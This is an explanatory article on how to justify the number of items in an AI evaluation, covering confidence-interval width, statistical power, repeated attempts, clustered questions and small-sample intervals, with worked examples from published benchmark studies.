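# Justifying the Sample Size of an AI Evaluation: Interval Width, Statistical Power and Budget

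## What a sample-size justification has to show

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do by scoring it on a set of items, such as exam questions, programming problems or simulated computer networks to break into. Using more items makes the score depend less on luck, but each one takes computing time and often the time of an expert who writes or grades it. A sample-size justification is the evaluator's reason for thinking that the number of items is large enough. Many published evaluations report no statistics on which to base one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

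Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks, allows one attempt at each, and the model solves 62. The unit is the task, so the sample size is 100. Was that enough?

### One score, three purposes

Whether 100 tasks are enough depends on what the evaluator wants the 62% for. The evaluator may only want to estimate how capable the model is, and then needs to know how far 62% may be from the true value. Or the developer may have announced a capability threshold, say 50%, at which it will strengthen safeguards or make a different decision, and the evaluator has to determine whether the model is above it. Or the evaluator may want to know whether the model beats its predecessor, which solved 55 of 100 tasks. As the arithmetic below shows, 100 tasks give a rough estimate of capability, a fairly clear answer about the 50% threshold, and almost no indication of whether the model beats its predecessor.

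All three purposes can appear in a single document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives capability scores on dozens of benchmarks. It also compares a score on automated influence campaigns with the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, and calls the result inconclusive. On factual questions, it puts Mythos 5.1 slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, but "within error bars". A test with enough items for one of these purposes may have far too few for another.

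Guidance for evaluators makes the same connection. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), written by a group of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation first, because it shapes every later decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report evaluations, asks how the evaluator arrived at the sample size "for the intended analyses and decisions". Reporting only the number of tasks does not answer that question, however large the number is.

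### The standard error and the confidence interval

If the evaluator tested the model again on 100 new tasks of the same kind, the score would probably not be 62% again. It might be 58% or 67%. The standard error is the typical distance between such a score and the model's true solve rate, which is the rate it would show over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual estimate, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 0.049, which is 4.9 percentage points.

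A confidence interval turns this into a range. If scores scatter around the true rate in a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. Going 1.96 × 4.9, or about 9.5 points, to either side of 62% gives a 95% confidence interval from 52.5% to 71.5%. The 9.5 points are the interval's half-width, which pollsters call the margin of error. The bell curve is only an approximation for pass-or-fail scores, and Arawjo warns against relying on it for the small custom test sets that many evaluators use.

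The "95%" describes the method over many uses, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If evaluators computed such intervals repeatedly, and their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or misses it, so the figure does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 52.5% and 71.5%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies on how people interpret statistics, found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but that a high proportion still overstate how certain an interval is.

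An evaluator who only wants to describe the model's capability needs only the interval, and 100 tasks were enough if a half-width of 9.5 points is tolerable. That is narrow enough to distinguish this model from one that solves a fifth of the tasks, but too wide to support any claim that depends on whether the true rate is 60% or 65%.

### Testing a claim

Evaluators traditionally use a significance test to decide whether a model's true rate is above a threshold. They assume a particular value for the true rate, say exactly 50%. The test then gives the P value, which is the probability of a score at least as far from 50% as the one observed, if that assumption and all the others behind the calculation were correct. A score of 62% is 12 points, or about two and a half standard errors, from 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly 1.3% of repetitions. By convention,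 a P value of 0.05 or less is "significant", so the test rejects 50% and the evaluator has decent grounds for saying that the model is above the threshold.

If the threshold were 60% instead, the model's score would still be above it, but only by two points, less than half a standard error. The P value would be about 0.68, and the test would not reject 60%. That would be no evidence that the model's true rate is 60%, or that it is below 60%, because the same data also fail to reject 70%. As Greenland and colleagues point out, a large P value often means only that the data do not distinguish among many competing hypotheses.

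The interval already contained all of this. The rejected value, 50%, lies outside the range from 52.5% to 71.5%, while 60% and 70% lie inside it. This is no coincidence: Greenland and colleagues describe a 95% interval as the set of values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. An evaluator can therefore test any threshold by looking at whether the interval includes it. (The match is exact only when the test and the interval use the same standard error. Some common tests use a slightly different one, which can matter for values close to the edge.)

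Comparing two models works the same way, except that we estimate the difference between their scores. The new model solved 62 tasks and its predecessor 55, so the estimated difference is 7 points. If each model was given a separately drawn set of 100 tasks, both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference, about 7 points, is larger than that of either score. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −7 to +21 points, so the new model may be much better than the old one or somewhat worse.

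The evaluator has to compute the interval for the difference between the two models' scores. Checking by eye whether the models' own intervals overlap can mislead, and Greenland and colleagues list it among the common misreadings of intervals. Had the predecessor solved 48 tasks, its interval would have run from about 38% to 58% and overlapped the new model's by more than five points, yet a direct test of the 14-point difference would have given a P value of about 0.04. The interval for the difference can also be much narrower when both models attempt the same tasks, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks then affects both scores.

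### Two kinds of error, and power

A test can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or Type I error, is rejecting a true hypothesis, as when the evaluator announces an improvement but the new model is no better than the old one. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to reject a false hypothesis, as when the new model is better but the test doesn't detect it. The 0.05 cut-off limits false positives to 5% of the cases in which the hypothesis is true. It doesn't limit false negatives, whose frequency depends on the size of the true effect and the size of the sample.

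Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that the test will give a significant result if the true effect has a specified size. It equals one minus the false-negative rate for that effect. Suppose that in the comparison above, with 100 separate tasks for each model, the true solve rates are 62% for the new model and 55% for its predecessor. The test then has a power of about 17%, so an evaluator would report "no significant improvement" about five times out of six, even though the improvement was real. For a true difference of 10 points, the power is about 30%. At 20 points it exceeds 80%, the level many researchers treat as adequate.

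So 100 tasks per model would be enough for an evaluator who cares about 20-point gains, but the study had little chance of detecting a seven-point gain, which might be enough to make another evaluator switch models. Evaluators have to name the effect that matters to them before they can judge a sample size, and the data cannot supply that number. Lakens's *Sample Size Justification*, the fullest treatment of the subject, written for psychologists, makes the related point that because the true effect is unknown, researchers can plan for adequate power only against an effect they specify, and must then defend the choice.

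Power is also easy to misinterpret after the results are in. If the specified effect exists, a test with 90% power will miss it in about 10% of many repetitions of the study. This does not mean that a single non-significant result has a 10% chance of having missed a real effect. Greenland and colleagues treat power as a tool for designing a study and recommend using the interval to interpret its result.

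Whether a sample is large enough depends even more on the purpose of the evaluation when the behaviour is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looks at red-team benchmarks, which consist of prompts designed to draw harmful output from a model. AdvBench, a well-known public set, has 520 prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the result is strong evidence against a harm rate as high as 1%. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts would be enough to keep the risk of wrongly clearing a model with that rate below 5%. But the same result would be almost no evidence that a new safeguard had halved the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, because it would be 77% as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one.

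### Why an evaluation has sampling error at all

One could reasonably object that there is nothing uncertain about the model's score of 62 out of 100. Unlike a pollster, who surveys only a sample of voters, the evaluator tested the model on every task in the set and counted the ones it solved.

The score on the 100 tasks is uncertain partly because the tasks are treated as a sample. Miller asks evaluators to imagine that the questions were drawn at random from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and that the aim is to learn about the skill that the whole population would measure. A different draw would have contained a few more easy tasks or a few more hard ones. The score is also uncertain because a language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

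Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise, and shows that their variances add up to the total variance. Either can occur without the other. In Wang's hypothetical example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both models are perfectly consistent, so repeating the test would change nothing. Model B is still not reliably better, because A's count would vary with a standard deviation of 5 over fresh draws of 100 questions, and a gap of two is well within that. Some evaluators' only error bar is the spread across repeated runs of the same questions, which would miss this variation completely.

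Sometimes the larger population of questions is irrelevant. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test whose questions are all public and a list of important unsolved problems. Someone who asks whether a model can settle P versus NP doesn't care how it would do on similar problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds its advice around this distinction. It separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, even when both are estimated from the same data.

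In the running example, the interval from 52.5% to 71.5% is for generalized accuracy. It is too wide if the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks. For a model that always answers the same way, the benchmark accuracy would be exactly 62%, with no sampling error. With a single attempt per task, the evaluator cannot tell how much of the 4.9-point standard error comes from the tasks and how much from the model's inconsistency. Separating the two requires repeated attempts at each task, which make it less clear what to count as the sample.

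A larger sample cannot fix an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Kaur says an evaluation meant to predict behaviour after release needs enough data, test inputs that resemble real use, and results that carry over beyond the particular prompts. Sample size directly affects only the first. The influence-campaign result in the system card for Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive, according to Anthropic, because the evaluation appeared saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, and because its targets were simulated people rather than real ones. Adding more simulated targets would not have fixed either problem. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out a dangerous level of research ability. The company still ruled that level out, but mainly on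 qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

### Six kinds of justification

Lakens lists six ways in which researchers account for a sample size: they measured (almost) the whole population, took what their resources allowed, aimed for an estimate of a certain accuracy, aimed for a certain power, followed a rule of thumb, or admit to having no justification. Researchers can combine these, and Lakens adds that whichever they give, how informative a study is depends on whether the sample size serves the study's goal. Measuring the whole population fits the rare evaluation in which only the fixed set of tasks matters. Researchers who follow a rule of thumb rely on someone else's reasoning, and there may not have been any. Lakens recalls that in 2005 psychologists commonly put 15 participants in each condition, and no one was really sure why. The comparison here covers three of the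 six. A *precision-based justification* sets the sample size so that the confidence interval should be no wider than a stated width. A *power-based justification* sets it so that a test has a stated chance, often 80% or 90%, of detecting a specified effect. A *resource-constrained justification* starts from the number that the budget allows and then states what a sample of that size can and cannot show.

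## Questions, repeated attempts and clusters: what the calculation must count

An evaluator who gives a model four attempts at each of 100 tasks gets 400 results. The sample size could be 400, 100 or something in between, depending on how the results vary and what the evaluator wants to conclude. Every sample-size formula, whether for interval width or power, takes a variance as input. If the 400 results carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, an evaluator who plans as if all 400 were independent will run a study half as large as it should be.

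### Splitting the variance

Miller writes a model's score on one attempt at one item as s = x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that item, and ε is the random deviation from x on that attempt, with mean zero. Because some items are harder than others, x varies between items, and Var(x) is its variance over the population of items. For each item, ε has variance σ², and E[σ²] is the average of σ² over the same population.

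Suppose the model makes K independent attempts at each of n items. Averaging the K attempts at an item divides the variance due to luck by K. It leaves x unchanged, because every attempt meets the same item at the same difficulty. So an item's average score varies by Var(x) + E[σ²]/K from one randomly drawn item to the next. (The two parts simply add, since ε averages zero on every item, easy or hard.) Averaging over n independently drawn items then divides the whole sum by n:

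Variance of the mean score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. More items shrink both parts, while more attempts shrink only the second.

On a pass-or-fail item, σ² equals x(1 − x). If p is the overall solve rate, the average of x(1 − x) is p − E[x²], and Var(x) is E[x²] − p². With one attempt per item, the total variance is the sum of these two terms, which is p(1 − p) however difficulty varies across items. So √(p(1 − p)/n) gave a valid standard error of 4.9 points for the model that solved 62 of 100 tasks, even though the size of each term was unknown.

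The split determines how much repeating the test would help. If the model always solves 62% of such tasks and never solves the rest, all 4.9 points come from the choice of tasks, and further attempts would not reduce the standard error. If it instead has a 62% chance on every task, four attempts at each would halve the standard error.

### What more attempts gain

Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of such a spread is 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. So luck contributes twice as much variance as difficulty when the model gets one attempt. For 100 items, the formula gives:

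| Attempts per item | Var(x) + E[σ²]/K | Standard error | 95% half-width | Single-attempt items giving the same standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 100 |
| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | 4.1 points | 8.0 points | 150 |
| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 200 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | 300 |

The second attempt at each item narrows the interval by almost two points. All the attempts after the fourth, however many there are, narrow it by little more than one. No amount of repetition will get these 100 items to a half-width of five points, whereas 400 single-attempt items would get there with the same 400 attempts that four rounds of the original 100 use up. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, make the same comparison for a case where difficulty contributes five times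 as much variance as luck: 100 items with four attempts each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 items with 40 attempts each. (The cheapest mix also depends on what a new item costs, which matters when the budget is fixed.)

How much repetition helps on a real benchmark depends on the ratio of the two variances. The intraclass correlation, ρ = Var(x)/(Var(x) + E[σ²]), summarizes this ratio. It is the share of single-attempt variance that comes from differences between items, and also the correlation between two attempts at the same item. Repetition can cut the variance by at most a factor of 1/ρ, which is 3 in Miller's case.

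The measured benefit of repeated runs varies a great deal. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. Repetition could reduce the median model's variance by a factor of only 1.34, which would narrow its confidence interval by 14%. The most erratic model's interval could narrow by 23%. These gains are limited because on about 80% of the problems a model either passed all five times or failed all five times.

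On *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a 200-question benchmark for AI agents that operate scientific simulation software, GPT-5.1 was right on all four attempts or wrong on all four for only 41% of questions. The expected figure would be 40% if difficulty were spread evenly, as in Miller's example. Mustahsan and colleagues found that ρ varied widely on a single benchmark, GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use. GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.304 on the hardest questions, so repetition could cut its variance by a factor of about 3.3. GPT-5 had a ρ of 0.774 on the easiest questions, so repetition could cut its variance by a factor of only about 1.3. An evaluator therefore shouldn't borrow a value of ρ from another benchmark, or even from another model. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs.

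Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, reduces the luck in its answers, but Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the lower setting. Suppose the questions are true-or-false, with difficulty spread evenly as before. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets right an item it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. Luck disappears, but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for a single attempt is the same as before, and repeating attempts can no longer reduce it.

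### When results come in clusters

Someone who treats four attempts at each of 100 items as 400 independent results would compute a standard error of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points, instead of the 3.5 in the table. Miller warns against this pooling, but the mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for the standard error of an overall score, although they split the variance correctly later in the same paper. The correct method is to average the attempts at each item into one score, then compute the standard error from the n item scores. The spread of those scores already includes any random variation that remains after averaging.

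The same problem arises among questions. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Suppose a cluster has m items, each item's score has variance v, and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the cluster's total is the sum of m variances equal to v and m(m − 1) covariances equal to ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average, (v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the items were independent, this variance would be v/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language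 Models*, traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same standard error.

Suppose a reading test has 500 questions, ten on each of 50 passages, with a ρ of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is about 135. At a score of 50%, the half-width is 8.4 points, compared with 4.4 if the clustering by passage is ignored. Doubling the number of questions per passage would raise the effective sample size only to 149, while doubling the number of passages would raise it to 270. The same formula applies to repeated attempts, since the attempts at one item form a cluster. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so four attempts per item give a design effect of 2, and the 400 attempts give the same precision as 200 independent ones, as in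 the last column of the table.

Miller measured the effect on three published tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about passages, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the measured ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ naive standard error | Effective sample size |
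|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides little more than a third as much information about a model's overall score, so the number of questions is a poor guide for choosing between them.

The variance is harder to estimate when there are few clusters. Anglin simulated checks of a text classifier on about 30 texts from each of 20 people. Intervals that used the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time instead of 95%. Anglin raised this to 94.7% by also replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, which depends on the number of clusters (here, people) and is about 2.09 for 20 clusters.

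Attempts may also be grouped by item, and items by passage. Evaluators can then fit a statistical model with a variance for each level. NIST uses mixed models for this, and *HiBayES* (2025) uses Bayesian hierarchical models.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

All of this applies to generalized accuracy, where the items represent a wider population. If only the fixed set of n items matters, the Var(x) term is zero and the variance of the score is E[σ²]/(nK).

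The unit to count also depends on the target. For the wider population, it is the item, or the cluster if items come in clusters, and adding more attempts per item soon stops helping. For the fixed set, it is the attempt, so an evaluator with enough computing time can make the interval as narrow as desired without writing new items. With 100 items, four attempts each and evenly spread difficulty, the standard error is 2.0 points for the fixed set and 3.5 for the wider population. Pooling all 400 attempts gives 2.5 points, which is wrong for both. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in real data. The interval from pooling all of a model's runs was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems in the test. When they resampled problems to allow for the choice of problems, they could not distinguish the models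 in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats the fixed set of questions as the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Other questions usually concern a wider population of problems, such as whether a training method narrows the range that models can solve. The evaluator should therefore choose the target that matches the intended conclusion. The variance from attempts is enough to support "model A scores higher on these 500 tasks", but an evaluator who wants to conclude that "model A is better at fixing software" must also count the variance from the choice of tasks.

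The wider target is awkward because hardly anyone draws test items at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent free problems on LeetCode, and they admit that treating these as a random sample is an idealisation. An interval for the wider target allows for chance in which items ended up in the test, but not for any systematic difference between those items and the tasks people care about. But leaving out Var(x) is harder to defend, because it means assuming that a different set of items would have given the same result.

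### Nine runs of the same 500 tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the most detailed measurements for a fixed set of tasks. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an AI agent must fix, with automated tests to check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model uses tools) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, making 60,000 attempts.

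The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent built on Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that runs large models is not perfectly repeatable. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then differed in a single phrase. This difference led to a different first search of the code, and only one of the runs fixed the problem.

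The gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs is larger than the typical difference between two runs. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average. That is still close to the two- or three-point improvements that many papers report from one run of each agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each agent needs as 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 0.05 level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.64 for 95% power. With σ at 1.5 points and Δ at 2 points, each agent needs 9 runs for 80% power and 15 for 95%. Detecting a one-point difference with 80% power takes 36 runs per agent.

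The unit in this calculation is the run, and σ measures only how much an agent's score changes when it repeats the same 500 tasks. The calculation omits the variation due to the choice of tasks, and the published figures indicate how large that is for a single agent's score. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. The full standard error for one run is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points, and removing the variance between runs leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of tasks. Averaging nine runs would cut the between-run part to 0.5 points but would not change the part due to the choice of tasks. The half-width would then be about 1 point for the agent's score on these 500 tasks, but about 3 points for how well it fixes such problems in general.

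When two agents are compared on the same tasks, part of the variance from the choice of tasks, which the nine-run plan leaves out, cancels. Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, also on SWE-Bench-Verified, and found that the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as luck did. For models this similar, the plan leaves out very little. If different tasks are difficult for the two agents, the plan may overstate the precision of the comparison by much more. More runs won't help, because with enough of them even a difference peculiar to these 500 tasks becomes statistically significant.

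### 468 pairs of runs, 36 tasks

A study of AI code editing shows how a plan can go wrong by counting the wrong unit. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested whether models edit programs better when each of a reviewer's comments is attached to the line it concerns, rather than delivered in a plain list. Seven models edited 36 programs under both conditions. (A run in this study is a single attempt at one program.)

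A pilot of 42 pairs of runs, with one run per condition in each pair, supplied the variances for the sample-size calculation. Detecting the pilot's difference in partial-credit scores required 55 pairs per model, and detecting its difference in the share of fully correct edits required 92 runs per condition. The resulting recommendation was to run each of the 36 tasks twice per condition, for 72 pairs, which met the first requirement but not the second. Lamberti ran each task 13 times per condition, for 468 pairs per model, well above both requirements.

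The calculation had treated every pair as independent, but repetitions of one task tended to show the same difference between the conditions. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. For the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. The design effect was largest for the correctness of the open-weight model qwen3-coder, where ρ was 0.95. By the design-effect formula, two repetitions per task would have carried about as much information as 37 independent pairs, and 13 repetitions carried about as much as 38.

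In the revised paper, Lamberti averages the repetitions and compares the conditions across tasks, so the sample size is 36. That is the number of tasks the author had built, not the result of a sample size calculation. The paper states that the planned power does not apply to the new analysis, and that more tasks, rather than more repetitions, would have increased power. The study could still detect large effects. Line-by-line comments raised the share of correct edits by 9 to 31 points for four of the five open-weight models. But the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power was about 21 points for qwen3-coder, and as little as 3 for some other models.

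Even 36 may overstate the number of independent tasks. Because Lamberti generated the tasks from templates, many share most of their code, and only 26 of the 129 comments in the line-by-line condition have distinct wording. The analysis treats the tasks as independent, though Lamberti concedes that their similarity may weaken this assumption.

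## Planning for interval width: estimating how capable a model is

An evaluator who only wants to estimate how capable a model is can first choose an acceptable half-width for the interval, then calculate how many items it requires.

### From a half-width to a number of items

For a pass-or-fail test with one attempt per item, the half-width of a 95% confidence interval is h = z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96, p is the solve rate and n is the number of independent items. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

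n = z²p(1 − p)/h²

With a solve rate of 50% and a half-width of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 384.2, which rounds up to 385. Other combinations give:

| Expected solve rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 897 | 2,017 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 | 865 |

Because h is squared, halving the half-width takes four times as many items. An evaluator needs 97 items for ±10 points, another 288 for ±5, and another 1,152 for ±2.5. This gets expensive when experts write the items. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for small evaluations, cites an estimated cost of $2 million for CUAD, a test of contract understanding with 510 documents labelled by law students and checked by attorneys. If each document were scored pass or fail, the half-width at a 50% solve rate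 would be 4.3 points. Halving it would take 1,530 more documents, which would cost about $6 million at the same price per document.

The formula requires a value for p, the rate the evaluator is trying to measure. The safe assumption is 0.5. Since p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², it is largest there, so any other true rate gives a narrower interval than planned. Assuming 0.5 usually adds few unnecessary prompts. Even if the true rate is 70%, the evaluator would need only 16% fewer. The excess is large for rare behaviour. An evaluator who expects a harm rate of about 1% might want an interval of ±0.5 points, because ±5 would be of little use. That takes about 1,520 prompts if the rate is 1%, but assuming 50% would give 38,416.

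The same calculation covers other designs if the evaluator replaces p(1 − p) with the right variance. For partial-credit scores between 0 and 1, this is the variance of the item scores, which cannot exceed 0.25, so 385 items are still enough for ±5 points. With K attempts per item, the variance is Var(x) + E[σ²]/K. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per item reduce the requirement for ±5 points from 385 items to 193 but double the total number of attempts to 772. If items come in clusters, the evaluator must also multiply n by the design effect.

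### Assurance

An evaluator who expects a 90% solve rate and therefore uses 139 tasks may still get an interval wider than ±5 points, because the interval depends on the observed score and a score below 90% gives a larger standard error. The half-width stays within 5 points only if the model fails at most 13 of the 139 tasks. Even if the true solve rate is exactly 90%, the chance of that is slightly less than one half.

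Assurance is the probability that the interval obtained is no wider than planned. To raise it, the evaluator has to plan for an unlucky sample rather than an average one. With about 175 tasks, the half-width would stay within 5 points roughly 90% of the time. For partial-credit scores, an unlucky sample is one whose scores are unusually spread out. If the true standard deviation of the scores is 25 points, the basic formula gives 97 items for a half-width of 5 points, and 90% assurance requires about 116.

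Assurance protects against chance variation in the score, but not against a wrong guess about the true rate. If the true rate in the first example is 80%, the expected half-width with 139 tasks is 6.6 points. A small pilot gives only limited help with the guess. A model that solves 27 of 30 pilot tasks has a 95% interval reaching down to about 74%, and planning for that rate takes 296 tasks. Assuming a rate of 50% avoids both problems, because the half-width computed from the formula then cannot exceed the target, whatever the observed score.

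Survey statisticians have long planned polls by their margin of error, but researchers who ran experiments mostly planned for power. For comparisons of two group means, *Obtaining Power or Obtaining Precision*, by Ken Kelley, Scott Maxwell and Joseph Rausch (2003), gave one method of planning for an expected interval width and another that adds a chosen level of assurance. Medical journals had been asking authors to report confidence intervals for years, and in *The Tyranny of Power* (2009) the medical statistician Martin Bland argued that researchers should plan their studies around those intervals too. Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland supplied formulas for the usual measures in epidemiology, such as differences and ratios of risks, in *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power* (2018).

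### Small samples and extreme scores

The formula relies on the bell-curve approximation, which can be poor with few items or with scores near 0% or 100%. If an evaluator expects a 98% solve rate and wants ±5 points, the formula gives 31 items. A model with a true solve rate of 98% has a 53% chance of solving all 31. The estimated standard error would then be √(1 × 0/31) = 0, and the evaluator would report a solve rate of 100% with no uncertainty.

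Bowyer and colleagues show this on real data from a 20-question test of how well models use software tools, where some of the intervals shrink to nothing and others extend beyond 100%. To find out how often such intervals miss the true solve rate, they ran simulations, where that rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 sets, and they repeated the process five times. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

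At 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

The 92.5% is an average over all possible solve rates, and much of the shortfall in coverage comes from rates near 0% or 100%. For a model with a true rate of 98%, a direct calculation gives coverage of only 87% at 100 items, because in 13% of evaluations the model solves every item and the interval shrinks to zero width. The problem is slight in the middle of the range. For the model that solved 62 of 100 tasks, the standard interval was 52.5% to 71.5%, and a better method gives 52.2% to 70.9%.

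That better method is the Wilson interval, from 1927. The standard interval uses the standard error at the observed score. Wilson's instead includes every possible true rate p whose own standard error would put the observed score p̂ within 1.96 standard errors of it, that is, every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). A true rate of 95% passes this test easily when a model solves 20 out of 20, so the interval cannot collapse to 100%. Solving the inequality for p gives a half-width (half the distance between the two ends) of:

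h = z√(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

To plan with it, the evaluator puts in the expected score and raises n until h is small enough. At an expected score of 50% this simplifies to n = z²/(4h²) − z², or about four items fewer than the standard formula. Near the extremes it can take many more:

| Expected score | Target half-width | Items, standard formula | Items, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 385 | 381 |
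| 90% | 5 points | 139 | 141 |
| 98% | 5 points | 31 | 52 |
| 98% | 2 points | 189 | 223 |

If the model solves all n items, the Wilson interval runs from n/(n + z²) to 100%. A perfect score on 20 items gives an interval of 83.9% to 100%, and raising the lower end to 95% requires 73 items.

In the simulations, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that treats every solve rate as equally likely before the test both had close to the right coverage, even for small samples. For the perfect score on 20 items, the Bayesian interval is 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an "exact" method, is safe but wider than necessary. For small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

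Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard interval works when its assumptions hold, and they deliberately name no exact sample size at which it becomes reliable. They argue on practical grounds that the alternatives take almost no compute and are no worse for large samples, which seems right. For planning, the choice of method hardly matters if the expected score is between about 10% and 90%, but an evaluator who expects a very high or very low score should use Wilson from the start.

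### How narrow is narrow enough?

All of this assumes a target width, but there is little guidance on how to choose one. Researchers planning for power have a convention of 80%, although Lakens says it lacks a solid justification. Lakens also recommends that researchers whose budget fixes their sample size explain what an estimate with an interval that wide would be useful for. An evaluator who can choose the width can ask what an estimate would be useful for at each width before choosing one.

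One way to choose the half-width is to use the typical gap between successive models' scores. If a new model typically scores 7 points more than the last, a half-width of 7 points, which takes 196 tasks, is just enough to distinguish a typical new model's score from the old one, treated as fixed. But the old score also has sampling error, so a real comparison needs the interval for the difference between the two scores. The gap may also shrink as scores approach 100%, and a test that was large enough for earlier models would then be too small.

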